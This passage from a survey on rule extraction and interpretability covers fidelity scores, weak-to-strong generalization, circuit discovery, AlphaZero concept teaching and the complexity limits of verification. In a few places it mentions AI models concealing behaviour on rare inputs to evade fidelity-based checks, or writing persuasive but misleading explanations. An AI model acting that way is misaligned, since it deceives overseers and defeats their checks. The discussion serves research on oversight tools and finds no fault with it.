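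Recovered advantage can be negative. Eshbaugh (2025), in *"Faithful to What?"*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs) to the network's predictions. The scores are R², the share of variation a model accounts for. The linear model scored 0.92 for fidelity, but only 0.67 against the true costs. Against those same costs, the network scored 0.87, and an ordinary linear model trained on them scored 0.78. Recovered advantage is therefore (0.67 − 0.78) / (0.87 − 0.78), or about −120 percent.

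That loss is suspiciously large. If Eshbaugh fitted and tested both linear models on the same inputs, the scores imply that a simple linear correction would have removed about 85 percent of the network's remaining error, which is implausible for a well-trained network. The experiment still illustrates that a linear model can score high on fidelity to a network while losing everything the network added.

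### The same ratio in weak-to-strong research

AI safety researchers use nearly the same formula for a different problem. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak supervisor can bring out the abilities of a stronger model, as people may need to do with superhuman AI. They trained a small model on true answers and used its error-prone answers to train a large one. They also trained a copy of the large model on true answers, to serve as a ceiling. Their measure was:

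performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

On language tasks, a GPT-4 student trained on answers from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct answers. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the training also encouraged confident predictions. Results were much poorer when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

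Imitation has opposite effects on the two ratios. In rule extraction the teacher is the network, at the top of the gap, so a tree that imitates it perfectly scores 1. In weak-to-strong research the teacher is the weak supervisor, at the bottom of the gap. A student that imitates it perfectly, errors included, scores 0, as the research group EleutherAI points out. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that, under idealised assumptions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

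The two ratios also measure different kinds of success. When the weak-to-strong score is high, the large model is applying what it knows to the task, but nobody can read that knowledge because it is still in the weights. A high recovered advantage means that an equivalent amount of predictive power now exists in a form people can inspect.

Both ratios require true answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that people will not have these for tasks they cannot evaluate, so the recovery of superhuman knowledge can't be measured until experiments or proofs supply them. Both ratios are also unreliable when the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is small. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a gap of 8.2 points on 500 mathematics problems and 10.8 points on a test set about ten times larger, for the same weak model and ceiling. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong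 Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one weak supervisor scored higher than the ceiling, which makes the ratio meaningless.

### Which inputs the score covers

A fidelity score is an average over a set of inputs, so a description can score well while being wrong about the inputs that matter. If a model conceals something on one input in 1,000, a description that is wrong about every such input can still have 99.9 percent fidelity.

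Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured this for local explanations, which describe a model's behaviour around one particular input. Burger trained a network on an artificial two-class problem, chose 50 points where it was almost undecided, and fitted a simple model to its predictions around each point. The average squared difference between the network's probabilities and the simple model's was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the point. Only about 4 percent of inputs sampled from the neighbourhood are that close, so they barely affect the overall average. The simple model's error was 74 percent lower overall than the error from always predicting the network's average probability, but only 26 percent lower near the point it was meant to explain.

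Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on held-out cases from the datasets they used for training. This is reasonable for a tree that will classify similar patients. But a scientific law is most valuable when it applies to cases unlike those already studied, and safety researchers want to know how a model will behave in situations that have not yet arisen.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested how fidelity changes outside familiar data. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict closing brackets in long nested sequences. They then simplified the numbers that determine which earlier brackets affect each prediction. One method clustered similar values, as researchers had long done to extract automata from recurrent networks. Another kept only a few dimensions.

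With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often gave different answers. It seemed to preserve whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but lose finer distinctions that the original needed for new patterns. A third simplification made each prediction depend on a single earlier bracket. It was slightly more accurate than the original on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, so it would instead have made the original look more capable than it was.

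The researchers found a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. But the losses occurred where the original model had learned something general, which is what someone looking for new knowledge would most want to keep.

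Fidelity can also stay the same while the extracted model's usefulness changes. In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian housing data from the middle 80 percent of the income range and fitted a linear model to the network. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both that range and the richest tenth, but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth. The linear model predicted prices clearly worse than the network in the middle range but better in the richest tenth.

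Current tools for reading activations have the same weakness. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known concepts so they could check which concepts a tool recovered. They trained sparse autoencoders and simple probes on some combinations of concepts and tested them on others. Both could do well on familiar combinations and fail on new ones. The autoencoders failed mainly because many features in their learned dictionaries pointed in the wrong directions. With the correct dictionary and a slower method of finding the active concepts, the researchers recovered the concepts almost perfectly. That failure therefore came from the tool, although nobody has the correct dictionary for a real model.

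Researchers have found similar limits in circuits, the subsets of a model's components and connections that they identify as carrying out a task. They test a circuit by replacing the signals from the rest of the model and measuring how much of the original behaviour remains. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used prompts that list objects in boxes and then ask what one box contains. A circuit found from questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions, where 1 means it fully reproduces the model's behaviour, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Across four tasks and three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of those pairs.

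The score can also rank the wrong circuit higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size by how often they gave the model's own answers to new prompts, including its mistakes. This is the standard that Zhou proposed for understanding a network. In 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on which of four automated methods found the circuits, the usual score ranked the circuit that matched the model less often above the other. Part of the cause is that replacing signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases. However, the paper's own measure of agreement also involves replacing outside signals, so it too may mismeasure how well a circuit describes the intact model.

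## Comprehensibility: short descriptions and teachable ones

Comprehensibility depends on the reader, so measuring it requires testing people, but researchers usually measured the length of the description instead. People can read a short description without learning anything from it, and anyone who hopes to get new science out of a network needs a description they can learn from.

### Two ways to count the same tree

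Craven and Shavlik measured their trees by the number of questions and by the number of symbols. A question about a single feature counts as one symbol, and an m-of-n question counts as n. These are the averages for TREPAN and C4.5:

| Problem | C4.5 questions | TREPAN questions | C4.5 symbols | TREPAN symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 | 11.8 | 17.5 | 20.8 |
| Promoters | 11.2 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 23.8 |
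| Protein coding | 155.0 | 10.0 | 155.0 | 36.0 |
| Voting | 20.1 | 11.2 | 20.1 | 20.8 |

TREPAN's trees have fewer questions than C4.5's on all four problems, but more symbols on three of them, including about twice as many on promoters. The two counts differ even more for ID2-of-3 on protein coding, where its trees have less than half as many questions as C4.5's but nearly three times as many symbols. Craven and Shavlik argued from these figures that TREPAN's trees were as comprehensible as conventional ones, but they did not test this with readers.

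TREPAN's user also caps the number of questions in the tree, and so decides how much fidelity to trade for brevity. C4.5 had no cap, which may explain part of the gap between TREPAN's 10 questions and C4.5's 155. Craven and Shavlik reported fidelity for only one cap, so their results don't show how much more of the network's advantage on protein coding a longer tree would have kept.

For Craven's five-input network, the trade-off between a decision tree's size and its fidelity to the network can be worked out by hand. The network outputs yes when x₁ is true and at least two of "x₂", "x₃" and "not x₅" are true. If each question tests only one input, the best tree with two questions matches the network on 28 of the 32 possible inputs. The best tree with four questions matches it on 30, and six questions are enough to match it on all 32.

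A single m-of-n question, "at least three of x₁, x₂, x₃ and not x₅", also agrees with the network on 30 inputs. It has a quarter as many questions as the four-question tree but the same number of symbols. We can't tell from either count which one a person would find easier to use.

### Whether shorter descriptions are clearer

Some researchers did test readers, and found that the form of a description matters as well as its length. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared several ways of writing down the same kind of classifier, including decision tables, which are grids that pair combinations of conditions with outcomes. According to *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), people who used the tables answered more accurately, quickly and confidently than people who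 used the other formats, and most preferred the tables.

Muggleton and colleagues also describe a 2016 trial by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec that compared two ways of organising if-then rules. In a decision list, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, while in a decision set, each rule applies independently. People who wrote descriptions of the classes were three times as accurate with the sets, and took less time. A likely reason is that interpreting the tenth rule in a list requires keeping the first nine in mind, a burden that a count of rules and conditions would not measure.

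Evidence on whether shorter descriptions are easier to understand is mixed. In a 2011 survey by Allahyari and Lavesson, people rated simpler models as more understandable in only one of two cases. Such ratings can be wrong because people can misjudge what they have understood.

Muggleton and colleagues tested understanding directly by giving 78 cognitive science students short programs that defined family relations as logical rules. Each program gave its relation a meaningless name, p, and the students answered seven questions about which people it connected. Defining "great-grandparent" takes eight rules if they can mention only fathers and mothers, but three with a helper concept that means "parent". "Ancestor" takes four rules with or without the helper.

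The published subgroup results imply that students averaged about 6.2 out of 7 on great-grandparent but only 4.2 on ancestor. The definition of ancestor is short but refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor), so a reader has to apply it repeatedly to trace a line of descent. All the students saw the four problems in the same order, with ancestor last, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. The helper concept, which greatly shortened the great-grandparent program, didn't improve scores in general. It seemed to help only when the program also hid the words "father" and "mother" and the students had not yet tried to name the relation. Even then the evidence was weak (p = 0.09, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 9 percent of the time).

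### Michie's criterion

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a stricter test in 1988. He distinguished three standards for a learning program. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches its hypothesis to people, who then perform better than they would have by studying the same data alone.

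Most rule extraction aimed to turn a weak learner into a strong one. Muggleton and colleagues wrote that nobody had documented an attempt to apply the ultra-strong criterion before they did. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, later expressed it as a difference between two average scores on new cases:

explanatory effect = score after studying examples with the explanation − score after studying examples alone

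In the first demonstration, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a fact about fictional chemicals. They showed 22 students positive and negative examples and asked them to write down the rule. Thirteen tried, and one succeeded. Excluding that student, the group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After the students saw the rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the same examples, their average rose to 5.24. Practice can't explain most of this rise, because another 21 students who saw the rules straight away averaged 4.33.

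The result shows that some concepts are hard to find in examples but easy to use once someone states them. It is less relevant to superhuman knowledge than it sounds, because the participants already understood what a grandparent is, even if few recognised the relation among the chemicals. Metagol also learns logical rules directly from examples, so it avoids the difficulty of extracting them from a network.

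*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes ultra-strong learning as a central goal for AI systems that do research. It notes that language models can write persuasive explanations that misrepresent the basis of their conclusions, and that testing people makes the quality of an explanation an empirical question. Michie's criterion can expose a persuasive but useless explanation, but not one that the model made up and that happens to help, so it doesn't test claims about latent knowledge.

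### Explanations that made learners worse

The explanatory effect can also be negative. Ai and colleagues tested this with the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses but looks different. Its nine territories lie on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program called MIPlain had learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves.

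Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose initial scores were close to average. All practised on example positions and learned which moves were correct. Half also saw explanations, in words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules. The explanations had no clear effect on performance in positions that could be won in one move. People who saw them did better on two-move wins than those who practised alone (p = 0.028), but their performance fell on three-move wins (p = 0.005).

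Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". They suggest that an explanation does harm when learning it means searching among more possible rules than working memory can handle, and that it doesn't help when applying it takes at least as much effort as working out the answer directly. The rule for three-move wins has seven clauses when written out in full. Hardly any of the online participants covered more than about two of them when describing the strategy in their own words. They may have remembered part of the rule and misapplied it.

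The harmful effect is better supported than the benefit. Making three comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold raises the chance of a false positive, and only the harmful effect remains significant under a common correction that lowers the threshold to 1.7 percent. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect. The researchers used the same experiment to estimate how much people could take in and to test the window, so the window's exact limits are tentative. They suggested teaching complex rules in smaller pieces, and *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) follows this up by studying the order in which people learn concepts.

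Having a language model put rules into friendlier words may not make them easier to learn. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a paper with almost the same title as the 2018 study, compared people who learned alone with people who read either explanations from an automated system built on language models or short explanations by experts. The experts' explanations helped learners who had started with higher scores. The automated explanations did not, although they received higher ratings for quality. An explanation's apparent quality, like its length, is therefore an unreliable proxy for how well it teaches.

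### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

A study of AlphaZero has come closest to applying Michie's criterion to superhuman knowledge. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's network for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

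AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version would score about 61 percent against the weaker one, so these positions probably involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late. For each position, the search supplies a best line of play and several worse ones.

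A concept in this study is a list of numbers, v, with one number for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding the products gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. At each step t, let z⁺ₜ be the activations along the best line and z⁻ₜ those along an inferior line. The method solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

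The condition makes the concept at least as strong along the line that AlphaZero prefers. As written, it also allows an all-zero v, so a working version needs some minimum difference between the lines. Minimising the sum drives most of the entries in v to zero. Suppose two activations are 3 and 5 on the better line and 1 and 6 on the worse one. Then v = (1, 0) gives the lines scores of 3 and 1 using only the first activation. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. Because this is a convex optimisation problem, any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall.

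Schut and colleagues filtered the method's many candidate concepts in two stages. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. They collected positions that illustrated the concept and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of them. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

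The second stage tested novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions of variation in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from the grandmasters' games, whatever that number was. This removed another 27.1 percent, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. The filter shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's style of play better than the grandmasters', but a player might still know an idea that rarely appears in recorded games.

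### Teaching the grandmasters

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The published counts are:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
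|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The last grandmaster's final score is uncertain. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a preprint of the study, gives it as 44 percent, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. The six-point gain stated in the journal version also fits a total of 16.

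All four improved, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the journal version suggests. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the likely size of chance variation in that average) of 0.12. That standard error is too small to fit the published counts, in which scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Even if the individual changes were as similar as those totals allow, the standard error would be about 0.32, which would put the average gain less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven. If one counts only the direction of each change, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time.

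The puzzles before and after were different so that they would test more than memory. Schut and colleagues assigned them at random, so neither set should have been systematically easier, but with only four puzzles per concept, one easy position makes a large difference to the score. The grandmaster who started at zero gained the most, as one would expect if that first score was partly bad luck.

A more serious gap is that the study had no control group. Schut and colleagues compared concept positions with random positions from AlphaZero's games when they taught the student program, but not when they taught the grandmasters, who may simply have learned to expect surprising, slow-moving plans. They acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas. The concern is harder to dismiss because the student trained on concept positions improved more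 than the one trained on random positions, even on random positions. The concept positions were evidently good teaching material, but some of what they taught was general.

The study counts an answer as correct only if it matches AlphaZero's move, so the score measures a kind of fidelity: how often a grandmaster agrees with the program. AlphaZero is so strong that agreeing with it is usually wise, but a different move that was just as good would count as a mistake. Michie's criterion requires better performance at the task itself, and the study didn't measure whether the grandmasters won more games. Schut and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study. The results make it plausible that the best human players can learn something from a network's internals, but they don't yet show that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts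 the method found.

Experience with Go, where machines have been superhuman since about 2016, suggests that people can learn this way on a larger scale. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues in which human play improved after superhuman programs appeared, as players broke with traditional strategies. Players could learn from the machines' moves without anyone first finding concepts in the networks. An extraction method should therefore be compared with simply watching the machine play, which the grandmaster study did not do.

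### Concepts without names

The rules researchers extracted in the 1990s were about things people had already named, such as a patient's age, a vote in Congress or the nucleotide at a certain position. A rule could combine these in a new way, and a reader would still know what each condition meant. If a network's advantage depends on a concept people have never named, a rule about it can't be written in familiar words.

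*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that probes could accurately read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although it was trained without human games. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as "alien", but those layers may instead hold the familiar ideas in a form the detectors couldn't read, or may have discarded them after use.

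Schut and colleagues had trouble describing what they found. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to a square where Black can drive it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square where the grandmaster would have put it at once. The detour gets Black to move the pawn, which exposes Black's king, and White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, trading nine points for six by the usual count. The second puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and the sacrifice of a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims. They admit that it may not be clear what the examples have in common, and that a truly new concept might need a new term.

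Inventing the term is the easier part. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines need new shared words for each other's concepts. They demonstrated this with one new word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that makes its responses more varied. People already understand both qualities, so the demonstration shows that a new word can convey a human concept to a machine. Eliciting superhuman knowledge would require conveying a machine's concept to people.

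The experiments with family relations help distinguish the effect of a missing name from that of a missing definition. Students who correctly named the relation scored much higher than those who named it wrongly, 5.75 against 3.08 on the ancestor relation. But telling students to think of a name first didn't help, and Muggleton and colleagues note that understanding may have led to the name rather than the reverse. In the chemistry experiment, students applied a relation with an unfamiliar name because the rules defined it in terms they knew. AlphaZero's concepts have no such definition, and the only exact one is a list of numbers that refers to thousands of activations (one of the two layers studied has 16,384), which no grandmaster could use during a game.

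The grandmasters therefore learned from examples. This can pass on a skill that nobody knows how to put into words, but it loses much of what made extracted rules attractive, since anyone can inspect a rule for errors, work out what it implies for an untested case, or send it to a colleague. A grandmaster who has picked up a pattern from a few puzzles may have learned something slightly different from what the network represents, and only more puzzles would reveal the difference. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a model could teach such a concept through conversation, making up quizzes to find gaps in a person's understanding. It proposes testing whether the person can predict if the concept applies to a new position. This would measure their grasp of the concept more directly than asking them for the best move.

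Chess also makes it unusually easy to test a strange idea, since a player can try it against a strong program within hours. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) argues that people will adopt a machine's strategy only if they can learn it, pass it on and easily recognise that it works better. It describes games as a rare case where machines have changed how people solve problems. A chemist who learned from examples to pick out promising compounds, but couldn't say what they had in common, would have to make and test the compounds to find out whether the skill was real.

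## Why rule extraction did not scale

Rule extraction worked on small networks but mostly not on larger ones. Researchers usually say that the methods "did not scale", which can refer to difficulty with any of three tasks: finding a description of the network, reading that description, however long it is, and checking that it is true of the network. Faster computers speed up the search, but they can't shorten the description of what a network has learned. Whether today's tools will do better depends on which of these tasks limited the earlier methods.

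### Finding a description

Subset search gives 252 rules for a unit that needs any five of its ten inputs, and 184,756 for a unit that needs any ten of twenty. Each additional input doubles the number of sets the search may have to consider, so 20 inputs allow about a million sets and 100 inputs allow about 10³⁰. A unit in a current language model can have thousands of inputs.

This might only mean that subset search is a poor algorithm. Complexity theory studies whether any algorithm could do much better. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if an algorithm can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time when given the right evidence. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP, and most theorists believe no polynomial-time algorithm solves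 them. An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP.

Mostefa Golea applied this theory to rule extraction in 1996, and Diederich (2008) summarises the results in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*. Finding the shortest set of if-then rules for a trained feedforward network is hard in the worst case. Finding the best m-of-n rule is hard even for networks without hidden layers, which the first result does not cover. Golea also showed that Craven and Shavlik's 1994 algorithm, a forerunner of TREPAN, can take more than polynomial time. According to Zhou, Golea found that extracting rules from a network and learning them directly from data are both NP-hard in many cases, so having a trained network provides no general shortcut.

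Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, asked how hard it is to explain a single answer, and compared three kinds of model. All the inputs and answers are yes or no:

| Question about one answer | Decision tree | Single unit | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
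| Is there a set of at most k input values that settles the answer? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of input values settle the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a yes? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a coNP problem, "no" is the easy answer to confirm, because one counterexample is enough. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. Theorists believe #P-complete problems, which involve counting, are harder still.

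The first two questions are easy for Craven's five-input network because it is a single unit. When x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true and the other two inputs are false, the sum is 14 − 9 = 5 and the answer is yes. The inputs can be ranked by how much they support that answer. Changing x₁ would lower the sum by 6, and changing x₂, x₃ or x₅ would lower it by 4. Changing x₁ alone brings the sum to −1, so one change is enough to reverse the answer. The smallest set of values that guarantees the answer can be found by fixing inputs in ranked order and giving the rest whatever values lower the sum most. With x₁ and x₂ fixed, the sum can still fall to −3. With x₃ fixed as well, it can't fall below 1, so three values are enough. This procedure fails when there are hidden layers, because the effect of one input can then depend on the others and no single ranking exists.

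Finding the smallest set of input values that guarantees a model's answer is NP-complete even for a decision tree, so a model can be easy to follow step by step even when the shortest reason for its answer is hard to find.

These results apply even to networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues used a finer measure of difficulty to compare depths. They proved, under a standard kind of assumption, that the first question in the table is strictly easier for networks with six layers than for networks with 36, if the weights don't have too many digits.

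Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for circuits in the same way. One of their questions is whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's answers by itself. They proved that many such questions are intractable, and that some stay intractable even if an approximate answer is enough.

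They also found that it is easy to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which works but would fail without at least one of its components. The method puts the network's components in any order and looks for a point where adding the next one turns failure into success. Such a point must exist because the circuit fails with no components and works with all of them. Repeatedly halving the range finds one in about 20 tests for a million components. But the resulting circuit may contain many components that do nothing.

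### What worst-case hardness leaves open

If P ≠ NP, as most theorists believe, a hardness result rules out any method that is both fast and correct on every network. The networks people actually train could still be easier than the worst case. Software routinely solves large scheduling and chip-design problems of kinds that are NP-hard in general. But nobody has shown that trained networks are easy, and a model that has learned to conceal something could be one of the harder ones.

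Changing the question slightly can also make a hard problem tractable. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) looked for sets of input features that, once fixed, keep a model's answer the same with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. For a single input, fixing one more feature can lower that probability, and finding a set from which nothing can be removed is NP-hard. If the probability is averaged over a whole dataset, fixing another feature never lowers it. A program can then find such a set in polynomial time, even for a neural network, by removing features one at a time until no more can be removed. The guarantee covers only that dataset, not unfamiliar inputs.

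Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found circuits in image-recognition networks with guarantees that go beyond a list of examples. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network on a shared input, then use a verification program to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount. The proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs within a small distance of the chosen images. Circuits found by the usual sample testing could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the image.

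The number of proofs needed depends on how small the circuit has to be. For a network with 1,000 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about ten proofs. Ensuring that no single component can be removed may take on the order of a million, and even that circuit may be larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that outputs 1 if an odd number of its six components output 1. One component copies the input x₂, and two others copy x₁. These three reproduce the network's answer because the copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing any one breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a one-component circuit that still works.

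The image networks in these experiments are standard test cases for verification software and are tiny compared with a frontier language model. The experiments show that guarantees are possible on real networks despite the hardness results, but not that the guarantees will extend to the largest networks.

### How long a faithful description must be

A better search algorithm would not help if the description it found were too long to read. There is a lower limit on that length. Suppose a description gives the network's answer on every possible input. Some fixed program, an interpreter, can read the description and apply it. The description and the interpreter together make up a program that behaves exactly as the network does, so they can't be shorter than the shortest program with that behaviour:

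length of description ≥ length of shortest equivalent program − length of interpreter

The interpreter is the same for every network, so its length hardly matters when the network is large. The length of the shortest program is called the Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute it in general, but the length of any program that works, including one that stores the network's weights, is an upper limit.

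The limit is severe when a network has memorised things that follow no pattern. Suppose it has learned the results of a million coin tosses, which take up a million bits. Fewer than one in 1,000 such sequences can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few shorter descriptions for each sequence to have its own. Language models store many facts that are nearly as arbitrary, such as people's dates of birth. A complete description of such a model would have to include those facts, however good the extraction tools became.

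The limit on how short a description can be applies only to descriptions that are complete and exact. A description that is right 95 percent of the time can be much shorter. Someone looking for one scientific regularity doesn't need details such as dates of birth, and the regularity might fit on one line. But showing that a model conceals nothing requires something much closer to a complete account.

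Some of the length of extracted rules was avoidable, because it came from the language researchers wrote them in. Suppose a network combines 81 inputs into one answer using 40 units in four layers, and each unit has three inputs and is on when at least two of them are on. Describing one unit takes three if-then rules, such as "if a and b are on, the unit is on". Each rule for a second-layer unit mentions two first-layer units, which have three rules each, so describing two layers using only the network's inputs takes 3 × 3² = 27 rules. Three layers take 3 × 27² = 2,187, and four take 3 × 2,187² = 14,348,907, each with 16 conditions. None of those rules is redundant. But if rules can refer to units by name, 40 rules of the form "at least two of these three" describe the network exactly.

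The short version is useful to a reader only if the 40 names mean something, and in ordinary networks the individual units often don't.

### When extraction met deep networks

By 2023, researchers had published 81 distinct rule extraction methods for feedforward networks, but El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most were for networks with no more than three hidden layers. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2016 review, had found much the same and suggested treating deep networks as black boxes. That avoids the complexity of the hidden layers but gives up any evidence about how the network reaches its answers.

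DeepRED, published in 2016 by Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, was the best-known attempt to extend decompositional extraction to deep networks. It builds on an earlier method that fits decision trees to the hidden and output units of a shallow network. DeepRED fits trees for every layer, turns them into rules and merges these until they use only the network's inputs. It also prunes inputs that seem unimportant. The merging step produced the 14 million rules in the example above. A successor, REM-D, saves time and memory by merging rules as soon as it generates them. But El Mekkaoui and colleagues report that the running time of both methods can still grow exponentially with the network's depth. A later method, ECLAIRE, was designed to avoid this. Their review also notes that decompositional methods can produce too many redundant or irrelevant rules, and that researchers have paid too little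 attention to removing them.

*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) measured the trade-off between rule length and error. It describes each unit by an m-of-n rule about other units and chooses the rule with the lowest combined penalty for error and complexity. With no weight on complexity, the method picks the most accurate rule, however long, but with enough weight it may pick an empty rule that always answers yes. For the internal layers, the study often found no rule that was both simple and accurate. The final layer was much easier, and rules that mentioned as few as three of 128 units often agreed with the network more than 99 percent of the time. But those three units are hidden units, so most of the explanation still depends on explaining them.

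The study may make the internal layers look somewhat worse than they are. It measures a rule's complexity by counting the conditions when the rule is written out in full as if-then rules. "At least ten of these twenty" therefore counts as 1,847,560 conditions before any rescaling, although people can read it in one line. A different measure might favour some rules that this one rejected, but it would not make an inaccurate rule accurate.

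The inputs to modern networks also make extracted rules hard to interpret. Diederich extracted rules from a support vector machine, another hard-to-interpret classifier, trained to recognise the topics of business news articles. The tree-learning program couldn't handle the full vocabulary efficiently, so it used only 200 words. Even then, one rule had 11 conditions, each setting a maximum frequency for a word stem such as "oil", "jordan" or "hous". A rule about individual pixels would be even harder to interpret.

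### Checking each rule against the network

An extracted rule may be short and convincing but wrong about the network, and checking it can be hard. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) studied rules of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one", which must hold for every input. Wurm proved that checking such rules is coNP-complete for networks that use ReLU, a common activation function that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The result covers both ordinary if-then rules and m-of-n rules.

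The proof also shows that checking a rule can take a lot of computation because a network's ReLU units can be on or off in so many combinations. For any one combination, the whole network reduces to linear equations, and linear programming can quickly check whether any input that produces it breaks the rule. But 40 units allow up to about 1.1 trillion combinations, and 300 can allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verification programs can often rule out large groups of combinations at once, but Wurm's result implies that no known method does this efficiently for every network.

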